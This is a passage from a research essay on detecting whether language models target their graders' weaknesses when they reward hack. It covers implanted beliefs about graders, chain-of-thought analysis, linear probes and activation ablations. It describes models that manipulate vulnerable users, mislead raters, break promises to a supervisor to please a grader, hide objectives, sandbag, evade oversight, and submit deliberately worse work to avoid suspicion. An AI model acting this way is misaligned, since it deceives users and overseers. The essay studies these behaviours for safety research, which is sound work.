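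Ordinary reinforcement can produce this selectivity. Suppose manipulation gains one point of reward with a vulnerable user and loses half a point with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.49 = −0.47, while manipulating only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02. Training therefore favours selective manipulation as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. The model could learn to respond to a few phrases that vulnerable users tend to use, without representing how the user will rate its answer, much as Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating when they received the inputs of the test environment.

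Researchers could test for this by varying the phrases and the vulnerability separately. They might give the trained model some users who say the familiar phrases but check every claim, and others who never say them but have a history of believing whatever they hear. If the model manipulates the first group, it has learned a cue. If it manipulates users who are actually vulnerable, including in ways that never appeared in training, it probably represents something more general about the user. The distinction between a cue and a representation of the evaluator isn't sharp, because an internal detector of gullible users is already a simple version of the latter.

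Human raters can be misled as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of incorrect outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

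These results show that training can widen the gap between human approval and correctness, but not that the models targeted the raters' weaknesses. Training could have reinforced confident explanations and hard-to-check code, which the models would then produce for any reader. The experiment did not vary how careful the models expected the reader to be.

A follow-up could tell the trained model either that its reader has three minutes or that its reader has an hour and a complete set of tests. People who do not know which message the model received would judge both sets of outputs under the same time limit. If the model is targeting the evaluator's weaknesses, its incorrect outputs should be more convincing when it expects a hurried reader. Researchers would need to match the outputs for length, because a model might honestly write a shorter and clearer answer for someone in a hurry.

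### When the model suspects a test

All these designs assume that the model believes what it is told about its evaluator. But a prompt that includes the fact that the tests do not count the records is odd, and a capable model may conclude that researchers are checking whether it cheats. It would then behave well in the condition where targeting should be most visible.

Suppose model B suspects a test in 80% of the runs where it can see the flaw, and in those runs drops repeats only 2% of the time. Its overall rate of dropping repeats when it can see the flaw falls from 58% to 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 13%. The interaction falls from 56 points to 11, and showing the tests appears to make the model more honest on average. With 100 programs in each condition, an interaction that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

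The model might also take the information as an invitation to exploit the flaw. METR points out that models may treat some of its tasks as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking. The model would then exploit the flaw because it thinks the user wants it to, so the interaction would overstate how readily it exploits flaws against the user's wishes.

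It helps to give the model equally detailed information in both versions, with one prompt saying that the tests count the records and the other saying that they don't. Placing the information in files that the model finds during ordinary work, as in Thaman's benchmark, makes it less conspicuous. Neither precaution is enough, since a convenient answer file can also look planted. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell that METR's prompt about medical research was contrived, and that the model might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Researchers can instead change the model's beliefs about the grader through training, which avoids announcing anything in the prompt.

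## Implanting false beliefs about the grader

The most direct test of targeted exploitation is to change what the model believes about its evaluator while keeping everything else the same, including the task, the prompt, the evaluator's real flaws and the files the model can open. Suppose researchers implant in one copy of a coding model the belief that graders of sorting programs check the number of records in the output, implant in another copy the belief that they don't, and give both the same request. If the model drops repeated records out of habit, both copies will drop them, but if it does so because it expects the grader to miss the loss, only the second copy will.

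At least one of these beliefs is false, and stating a false claim in a prompt may not make a model believe it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) puts the claim into the model's training data instead. Researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that treat the claim as established fact, then train the model to predict their text, as in pretraining. Afterwards, the model tends to act as if the claim were true even though the prompt never mentions it.

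Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research generate the documents in three steps. First, they write a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim holds. A language model then breaks the description into separate facts, and finally expands these into about 4,600 documents totalling roughly 10 million tokens. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model responding to it, because the finetuned model might copy any behaviour it had read about.

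### Biases that a model had only read about

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used SDF to build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test whether a method detects it. This one exploited the errors of reward models while hiding that aim. They first trained the model on documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 46 of these biases in conversation and held out five others. (The remaining one was probably a bias against admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour, which a separate stage covered.) The model also exploited the five held-out biases.

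Training had never rewarded the model for exploiting those five biases, so reinforcement cannot have built a separate habit for each one. The model's information about them came from the documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. For the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred response was the one that exploited more biases. They tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias applied.

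DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more. Finetuning on only the high-scoring responses made it exploit the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents. So whether the model exploited a bias did not depend only on whether it knew about the bias. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias applied but the response ignored it. Ordinary finetuning on those examples would teach the model to ignore the bias too, while DPO would teach it little about a bias that neither response in a pair used.

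These models show that knowledge about an evaluator can guide exploitation, but they do not show that ordinary training produces models that use such knowledge this way. Sheshadri and colleagues generated most of their candidate responses by telling the model to maximize its reward-model score.

The models might also have learned to do whatever their documents mention, regardless of who is supposed to like it. To check this, the team showed models news articles that attributed a new preference, such as one for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original organism, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, came to favour the reward model's supposed preferences over other people's by an extra 11 percentage points. The Llama version showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, so its use of held-out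 biases may have little to do with beliefs about reward models in particular.

### How a belief about one party spreads to others

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure reward-seeking in models that nobody had deliberately trained to seek reward. They chose behaviours that most coding tasks allow and that have no right answer. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop, use single or double quotation marks, and write code that either handles errors or stops when one occurs.

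In the first version, the documents described one party's preference, such as the grader's or the user's, and the team measured how far the model's style shifted. They tested this on model organisms trained to please a known party. The shift was about the same whichever party the documents named, so the method could not identify whom the model was trying to please.

The organisms' reasoning showed why. One organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that EU law favors list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply, so it wrote list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also affect a model that cared only about users, since it might reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward. In the record-sorting example, a model that learned graders ignore missing records might conclude that nobody minds losing them.

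The remedy is to train on documents that give the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, a wish to serve users can't easily explain the difference, because the documents say that users want the opposite. The team also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an invented EU regulation that they expected to have little influence on coding. They gave each party the same number of documents and almost exactly the same number of tokens.

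### The log-odds gap

Let R₁ be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the opposite. Let R₂ be how often it uses the same style when the two preferences are reversed. The contrastive gap in log-odds is

Δ = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds help when one style is very common or very rare. A rise from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while one from 45% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.4, although both are rises of 9 percentage points. To avoid infinite values, the team adds one imaginary output with the style and one without, so a style that never appears in 300 outputs gets a rate of 1/302.

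The team also extended the method to honesty, using an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. In the test, a coding agent needs a restricted tool to finish its task but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

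| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, log(0.87/0.13) is 1.90 and log(0.09/0.91) is −2.31, so the gap is about 4.2. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one.

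The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before SDF as it did after training on the first set of documents, so nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made promise-keeping more prominent, whatever the documents said about rewards. Comparing two finetuned copies removes this side effect if it is about equally strong in both.

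The documents described situations much like the promise test, which may have helped the model recall them. But in a second test, where an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The gap Δ measures the difference between the influence of beliefs about the grader and the influence of beliefs about the other party. Suppose, as a simplification, that believing the grader prefers a style adds g to the log-odds of using it, and believing the grader prefers the opposite subtracts g. Beliefs about the other party add or subtract d in the same way. With a baseline of b, the log-odds are b + g − d in one copy and b − g + d in the other, so Δ = 2(g − d). A model that follows both parties closely can therefore have the same gap as one that follows the grader less closely and ignores the other party.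 Finetuning two more copies on documents in which both parties prefer the same style would distinguish these models. The table shows this for two invented models with b = 0.

| What the documents claim | Follows only the grader (g = 1, d = 0) | Follows both (g = 2, d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the style | 73% | 95% |
| Only the grader prefers it | 73% | 73% |
| Only the other party prefers it | 27% | 27% |
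| Neither prefers it | 27% | 5% |

The contrastive method uses only the two middle rows, where the models look identical.

### Recovering a known target

Before relying on the gap, Højmark and colleagues tested whether it could identify whom a model was trained to please. They built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they put the model in workspaces where the three parties wanted different things, told it to serve one of them, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing that party looked like the model's own goal instead of an instruction, and finetuned the model on the rewritten runs.

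On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured each organism's trained target for all three style choices. For example, when the grader's preference opposed the user's, how often the grader-pleasing organism wrote comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points.

The user-pleasing organism failed on the other three sets of tasks, where on average it slightly favored the grader over users. The team attributes this to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and earlier versions of this organism often reasoned that OpenAI's policies outrank a user's wishes. The team also describes it as the least robustly trained of the three, since it named users as its priority 82% of the time when asked directly, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time.

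One of the team's checks fits this explanation poorly. In new workspaces with conflicting wishes, the user-pleasing organism sided with its target in 72% of runs, no less often than the grader-pleasing one (67%) or the leadership-pleasing one (70%). These figures are rough, since each organism had only 54 runs. Evidently, an organism can favour users in one kind of conflict but show no preference for them under the contrastive method.

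A single gap in the grader's favour is therefore weak evidence that a model mainly serves the grader. Changes in the gap are more reliable. The user-pleasing organism's gap moved towards users on all four sets of tasks, compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. The model organisms are also an easy test, because finetuning on explicit displays of loyalty probably instils something shallower than long reinforcement learning would.

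### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. They then measured the copies' style on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these sets, the programming involves a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a compliance monitor, but the team scored only the style of the code.

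The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opponents. The team's estimated probability of a rise rounds to 1.000 for each. The gaps within pairs without the grader changed much less.

The rise varied across task sets. It was clear against every opponent on the short Python tasks and the promise-keeping tasks. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader's lead over users had grown was 0.17, so the lead more likely shrank. Of the 30 combinations of the ten added task sets with the three opponents, 20 had a probability above 0.95 that the grader's lead had grown.

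These probabilities account for chance in sampling the outputs, but not in the finetuning. The team trained one copy per setting and used the same copies for all 14 sets of tasks, so an unusual finetuning run would affect every set. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the style rates ended between 82% and 86%. That suggests modest noise, though the five document collections overlapped by more than 80% and the team used an earlier version of the recipe.

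Stable gaps between users, leadership and EU law don't prove that the grader's influence grew. If all three had lost the same amount of influence, the gaps between them would still have been stable and the grader's lead over each would have widened. This is unlikely because the EU regulation was invented and should have had little influence to lose, yet the grader's lead over it also grew.

The team also checked several simpler explanations. Later checkpoints reason at greater length, which gives them more chances to recall the documents, but the rise also appeared among outputs with similar amounts of reasoning. It appeared in raw rates as well as log-odds. Later checkpoints found the documents slightly less realistic, but the drop was similar for all four parties. As a model gets better at programming, its reasoning may also focus more on code quality, which could bring up graders more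 readily than users. The team suggests testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but has not done so.

All four checkpoints come from one run of one model family, and none had received safety training. The trend may not hold in other runs, or in released models whose later training could have reduced reward-seeking or only changed where it appears.

### Models trained to hack

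If reward hacking teaches a model to act on its grader's preferences, models trained to hack should have larger gaps than the models they were trained from. Højmark and colleagues tested two such models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The table gives the difference in how often each model wrote list comprehensions on short Python tasks, measured in percentage points toward the grader's preference.

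| Model | Average over three opponents, original to hacker | Against users, original to hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 to 86 | 29 to 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 to 15 | 0 to 7 |

Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with its larger increase. The result mostly held on the other task sets. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-keeping tasks, where the estimates were very uncertain because its code almost never handled errors, regardless of the documents' content.

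The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. A narrow habit of tampering with tests would not lead a model to change how it builds lists, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. This result is better evidence of a general disposition than a high hack rate would be.

But the experiment does not show that learning to hack caused the increase. It compares each hacker with its original model, not with a copy trained for just as long on the same tasks with the flaws fixed. The gap also grew during o3's training, which was aimed at general capabilities. Perhaps any long reinforcement learning run against automated tests makes a model more responsive to what graders reward. Running the contrastive method on a copy trained with secure tests would show how much of the 53-point increase in gpt-oss-120b depends on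 hacking.

### When the model recalls only one preference

The contrast works only if both implanted preferences influence the model while it writes code. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewards single quotation marks and used them, without recalling that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.

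In that situation the model faces no conflict, and belief transfer becomes possible again, since the model may simply have concluded that single quotation marks are good style. The promise test provides a clearer case. A late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, then planned to break its promise because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. The team selected both examples, which therefore do not show how often each pattern occurs.

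When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints usually named the right preference for every party, so they had not forgotten the missing preferences. The model organisms' recall was less even. In one setting, the leadership-pleasing organism correctly named EU law's preference only 27% of the time, but its recall reached 100% when the team repeated the finetuning without the documents about the leadership. In a closer analysis, it recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers but still gave the leadership's. Uneven recall can therefore result from which party a model is trying to please.

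If the same is true of o3, its neglect of the other parties is part of its reward-seeking. But a model trained for a long time on graded coding tasks might also think of graders more readily in such tasks without prioritizing them over the other parties.

To test whether better recall explained the rise, Højmark and colleagues kept only the outputs whose reasoning correctly attributed at least one preference and got none wrong. The average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. This check is weakened by how few early outputs it kept, at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's outputs on each of the ten added task sets, and by not requiring the model to recall both preferences. Limiting the comparison to outputs that mention both would be a stricter test of whether the model knowingly sides with the grader, although few early outputs would qualify.

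### Side effects and shallow beliefs

SDF is meant to change one belief, but the training can alter other behaviour. Some finetuned copies produced garbled text, which the team discarded (the o3 trend was the same with it included). After SDF, the organisms favoured their trained target in 37% to 46% of test conflicts, down from 67% to 72%. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models' behaviour on a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after finetuning. They finetuned both copies in the same way, so a general loss of skill is unlikely to explain a large gap between them, but it could still make the gap a poor estimate of how the original model would behave.

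Redwood's training had taught the gpt-oss hacker to edit test files. After SDF, it did so in only 2% of runs on a hackable coding task, no more often than the original model after the same finetuning. It still passed a deliberately impossible test more often than that model (39% against 16%), mainly by writing a special case into its solution.

Jose and Stastny found a different side effect when they used SDF to teach a model that reward hacking is acceptable. Even before any reinforcement learning, the model behaved worse in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Mixing in more ordinary text did not reduce the effect. Højmark and colleagues' main results are less likely to have this problem because their experiments concern harmless style choices rather than the acceptability of hacking. Documents about flaws in graders would carry more risk.

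Jose and Stastny's results also show that an implanted belief can pass many tests without having all the effects of a genuine one. Their model passed a range of tests for the new belief and even approved of its own hacks, yet learning to hack still made it more misaligned. Højmark and colleagues measured what a model does immediately after SDF, not how it learns from later training, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

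A capable model might also notice that a belief has been implanted. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 outputs for signs of suspicion, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They found one output in which a reward hacker considered whether the information about the grader might be a red herring. The search could detect only doubts stated in the outputs, and the team did not check how many of those it missed.

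SDF may also be hard to replace with a simpler method. When the team stated the preferences in the prompt instead, the gap did not rise consistently between the early and late checkpoints. They attribute this mainly to models suspecting a test. They trust the SDF result partly because it showed the increase they expected, so confirming that increase with another way of changing beliefs would be useful.

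### From a grader's preferences to a particular exploit

Contrastive SDF provides good evidence that some models' behaviour depends on what they believe a grader rewards, but it does not show that any particular exploit was aimed at a flaw. Choosing the quotation marks the grader rewards harms users only by going against a preference invented in the documents, and it involves no error in the grader. The promise test comes closer, since the agent gives up something its developers supposedly want. But the model still learned from the documents what the grader rewards, so it did not have to find a weakness itself.

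*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), also notes that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit could still respond to a grader's style preferences, so a large contrastive gap would not show that skipping tests was targeted.

A test of a specific exploit has to implant a belief about the flaw itself. Researchers could finetune one copy of the model that learned to drop repeated records on documents claiming that graders of sorting programs now count the records, and another copy on documents claiming that they do not. The task would state that the user needs every record, which leaves less room for belief transfer. Neither copy would see the tests or get any further reward. If the first copy dropped records far less often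 than the second, the exploit would count as targeted.

Similar exploit rates in both copies would be harder to interpret, because the exploit might be a habit or the model might not have recalled the implanted belief. To help distinguish these explanations, the documents could also describe a harmless preference of the same grader, such as single quotation marks, and reverse it for half of the copies. If the model adopted the grader's preferred quotation marks but kept dropping records despite documents saying that the tests would catch it, a habit would be the more likely explanation.

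Implanting a belief about the flaw would probably be harder than implanting one about quotation marks. Jose and Stastny found that SDF could create a new association but struggled to override an existing one. A model has no strong prior belief about which quotation marks graders score higher, but one rewarded thousands of times for dropping records has already learned that doing so earns reward. Researchers would therefore need to show that the model recalled the new claim while writing the program, not only when asked afterwards.

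## Evidence from the model's reasoning and internal activations

Implanting beliefs takes thousands of documents and several finetuned copies of a model. Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) or examine its activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text).

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that the tests never count repeated records, then drops those records. It evidently has information about the flaw, but it might have dropped the records anyway. Researchers could also look for that information in the model's activations, which would cover cases where it writes nothing about the tests. On its own, though, finding it there is weaker evidence of targeting, because a model that has read the test code probably encodes what the code checks whether or not it uses that information. The best evidence comes from altering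 the activations. If removing the information about the flaw makes the model keep the repeated records, without affecting anything else, then the exploit depended on what the model represented about its evaluator and was therefore targeted.

### What models write about their graders

Højmark and colleagues examined transcripts from two checkpoints of o3's training, using tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. In one example they selected, a user asked for an odd number while metadata showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Across the tests, the two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. If both figures cover the same transcripts, at least 7% contain such an action without stated reasoning about the grader, though some of those actions may have matched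 what the grader rewarded by coincidence. The rates would probably be lower on tasks not designed to elicit this behaviour.

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. "Metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task presents. For example, an agent fixing a bug might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, metagaming as measured by a language-model monitor increased on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

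Incentives also affected what the model wrote. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If this reasoning were just a verbal tic picked up in training, it would probably have increased in both versions.

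The model's stated reasoning about graders increased during o3's training, but successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments. In another test, where the model could falsify a survey for a safety board, it reasoned about oversight increasingly often, but there was no significant net change in how often it misbehaved. A rise in stated reasoning about graders is therefore a poor measure of exploitation. The rise coincided with the growing influence of implanted beliefs about the grader, so both may reflect the same change in the model.

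A model's stated reasoning is more convincing when it explains an otherwise strange action. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. A habit of copying answers would not have produced the worse solution, but the model gave a reason that explains it, writing that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

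Some actions are also hard to explain except as attempts to learn about an evaluator. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples on their reward-seeking tests. They cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the OpenAI model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. This conclusion fits targeted exploitation better than a fixed habit of looking for answers, but it is an interpretation of the agents' motives based partly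 on what they wrote.

### Missing, mistaken and rationalized reasoning

A model can act on information about its evaluator without writing it down. Beigi and colleagues had language-model judges look for explanations of exploits in their coding model's chain of thought, then asked the model about the programs it had submitted. About 33% of the exploit reasoning that the questions drew out was missing from the chain of thought. The share it left unsaid while coding is probably lower, since hints in the questions may have led the model to work out some answers only when asked.

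Training may also change what a model writes without changing its aims. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at a late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to stop writing about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming instead rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

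Readers can miss relevant reasoning even when the model writes it out. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for sources of oversight and feedback, and the researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. A search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed many of the passages containing these words.

Models can also be wrong about their graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might recognize an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following dangerous instructions, when it actually rewards refusing them. It was also hard to tell whether o3 believed it was in evaluation or training, because it used the two words somewhat interchangeably. An exploit that fails because the model misjudged its grader may still have been targeted, since a mistaken belief can still guide behaviour.

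A model that aims to please its grader can look loyal to users when it correctly guesses that the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues show a model choosing the option that users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. Only its written reasoning suggested that it wasn't acting out of loyalty to users.

Finally, the model's stated reason may rationalize something it was going to do anyway. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming Matters* describes the model going to great lengths to interpret a misaligned action as what its developers really wanted. Beigi and colleagues report a related pattern for a fixed set of programs that passed the proxy tests and failed the gold tests. At step 40 of training, the model judged 82% of these hacks correct in its reasoning. By step 200 that share fell to 14%, while the share it acknowledged as failures rose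 from 11% to 74%. The early judgments might have been rationalizations or honest mistakes, and the reasoning text alone isn't enough to tell which.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that we can't read the reasons for o3's misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, a critique of their post, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

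Access to a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor detect hacks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested language models as detectors on transcripts from several public datasets. Removing the reasoning raised the AUC of one small Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of a stronger one from 0.977 to 0.950. The reasoning evidently misled the weaker detector more than it helped, so measured rates of grader reasoning may also depend on which model reads the transcripts.

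Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its behavior by editing that reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier work showing that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected how often o3 misbehaved. For the record-sorting model, they could delete the sentence about the uncounted records and let the model continue from there. If it still dropped the repeats, that sentence was not necessary for the exploit, though the same information might remain in the model's activations.

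### What a linear probe can detect

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to indicate whether some property is present. One simple method averages the activations for examples with the property, averages those for examples without it, and subtracts:

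v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

The probe's score for a new activation h is (v · h)/|v|, which measures how far h extends in the direction of v. A high score suggests that the property is present.

Beigi and colleagues built three directions in their coding model's activation space, one for each of the direct-probe questions about correctness, the evaluator and the exploit. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model answered. Each direction was the difference between the average activations for answers that scored at least 4 out of 5 and those that scored at most 1.

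On held-out examples, the correctness probe predicted high-scoring answers with an AUC of 0.86, the evaluator probe with 0.90 and the exploit probe with 0.85. Probes fitted to shuffled scores did little better than chance. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, when the test examples used a family of exploits that the probes had not been fitted on, so the exploit probe was not just detecting one kind of exploit code.

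The table gives the training step at which each ability first appeared, by the team's threshold.

| What the model assesses | Step, from activations | Step, from its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Whether the evaluator would accept it | 43 | 47 |
| How it could pass despite failing the task | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began later, at about step 164. This order would be expected if the model learned to judge programs, then to predict the evaluator, then to find where the two disagree, and finally to exploit the disagreement. But the order could also reflect how hard the questions are. A clear verdict on correctness scores well even if it is wrong, whereas a high score for the exploit requires a specific mechanism. A model that improved at all three at the same rate would therefore reach the threshold for correctness first.

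The activations' small lead over the answers is also hard to interpret, because Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints might have encoded the same information in other directions.

The larger of two Qwen models gave better explanations and hacked more often. At the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave strong answers to all three questions for 10% of the hack programs and hacked 8% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 48%. These results are consistent with the idea that hacking requires knowledge of the evaluator, but larger models are also better at writing working exploits.

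The probes also have the same main limitation as the direct-probe score, because Beigi and colleagues measured the activations while the model read those same questions. The results don't show whether the model retrieves information about its evaluator while writing its own programs.

### Unwritten grader awareness in Claude models

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. An activation monitor can miss cases and raise false alarms, so the true share could be higher or lower.

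Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs would be graded. It describes this as a trend worth watching, with apparently only modest effects on behaviour. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, partly because the evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8 and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

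According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's linear probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represents easier-to-hack environments differently from harder-to-hack ones, and that the difference grew over training. This is more relevant than a general sense of being graded, since targeted exploitation requires some information about where an evaluator is weak. However, easily hacked environments may also differ from others in subject, length or difficulty, and a probe could pick up any of these.

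Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that grader awareness varied across groups of coding environments, increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. This pattern fits a model that responds to signs of grading, but it could also come from a habit triggered by how training tasks look.

Anthropic also intervened on the representation by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs. Steering against grader awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments, and Højmark and colleagues report that the steering also lowered training reward. The representation therefore seems to influence behaviour that training rewarded, which a probe alone could not have shown.

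But steering may change how a model communicates without making it exploit less. The reward could have dropped because the model gave up exploits, because it stopped tailoring its style to the grader, or because steering made its work worse. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by rescoring the steered outputs with a gold evaluator. If the proxy score fell while the gold score held steady or rose, the representation had probably been supporting exploitation. If both fell by a similar amount, worse work would be the more likely explanation.

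Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that finding is too broad to show whether grader awareness rose or fell.

### Removing a direction to reduce hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested more directly whether their coding model's exploits depended on the representations they had found. To ablate a direction v, they replaced each activation h at a chosen layer with

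h′ = h − α · ((v · h)/|v|²) · v

Setting the strength α to 1 removes the activation's entire component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer and α were chosen on separate validation data.

Ablating all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while adding them raised it. Control ablations of a random direction, directions computed from shuffled scores, and a direction associated with success at coding all reduced hacking by less. Ablating the three directions barely changed coding accuracy without an evaluator (from 0.61 to 0.59), but ablating the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44. The drop in hacking is therefore hard to attribute to a general loss of skill.

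However, the ablation also reduced the number of narrow-honest solutions, which pass the proxy and partly satisfy the gold tests, and increased the number of ordinary failures, which don't pass the proxy. So the model often failed outright instead of replacing its exploits with correct programs. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions play a causal role in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, but that removing them isn't a clean way to prevent hacking.

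This is the best evidence from inside a model that its exploits depend on something like a representation of the evaluator, but it doesn't establish targeted exploitation. The 26-point drop came from removing three directions at once, including one for explaining exploits. That direction may partly encode how to write an exploit, which a model acting out of habit would also need. Measuring the drop from removing only the evaluator direction would be more informative.

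### Why a successful ablation can still mislead

An activation direction that predicts one property can also have a component along another. Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the tests fail to count the records and 0 if they count them. The second is 1 for sorting tasks and 0 for others. The model drops repeats out of habit whenever it sorts, so its log-odds of dropping them are 8 times the second number, minus 4. The first number encodes the flaw in the tests but has no effect on whether the model drops repeats.

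Researchers now build a probe for the flaw from examples in which 85% of the tasks with flawed tests involve sorting, compared with 10% of the others. The difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0.75), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to unit length. The table shows what happens when they ablate this direction on a sorting task with flawed tests, and what would have happened if sorting had been equally common in both groups.

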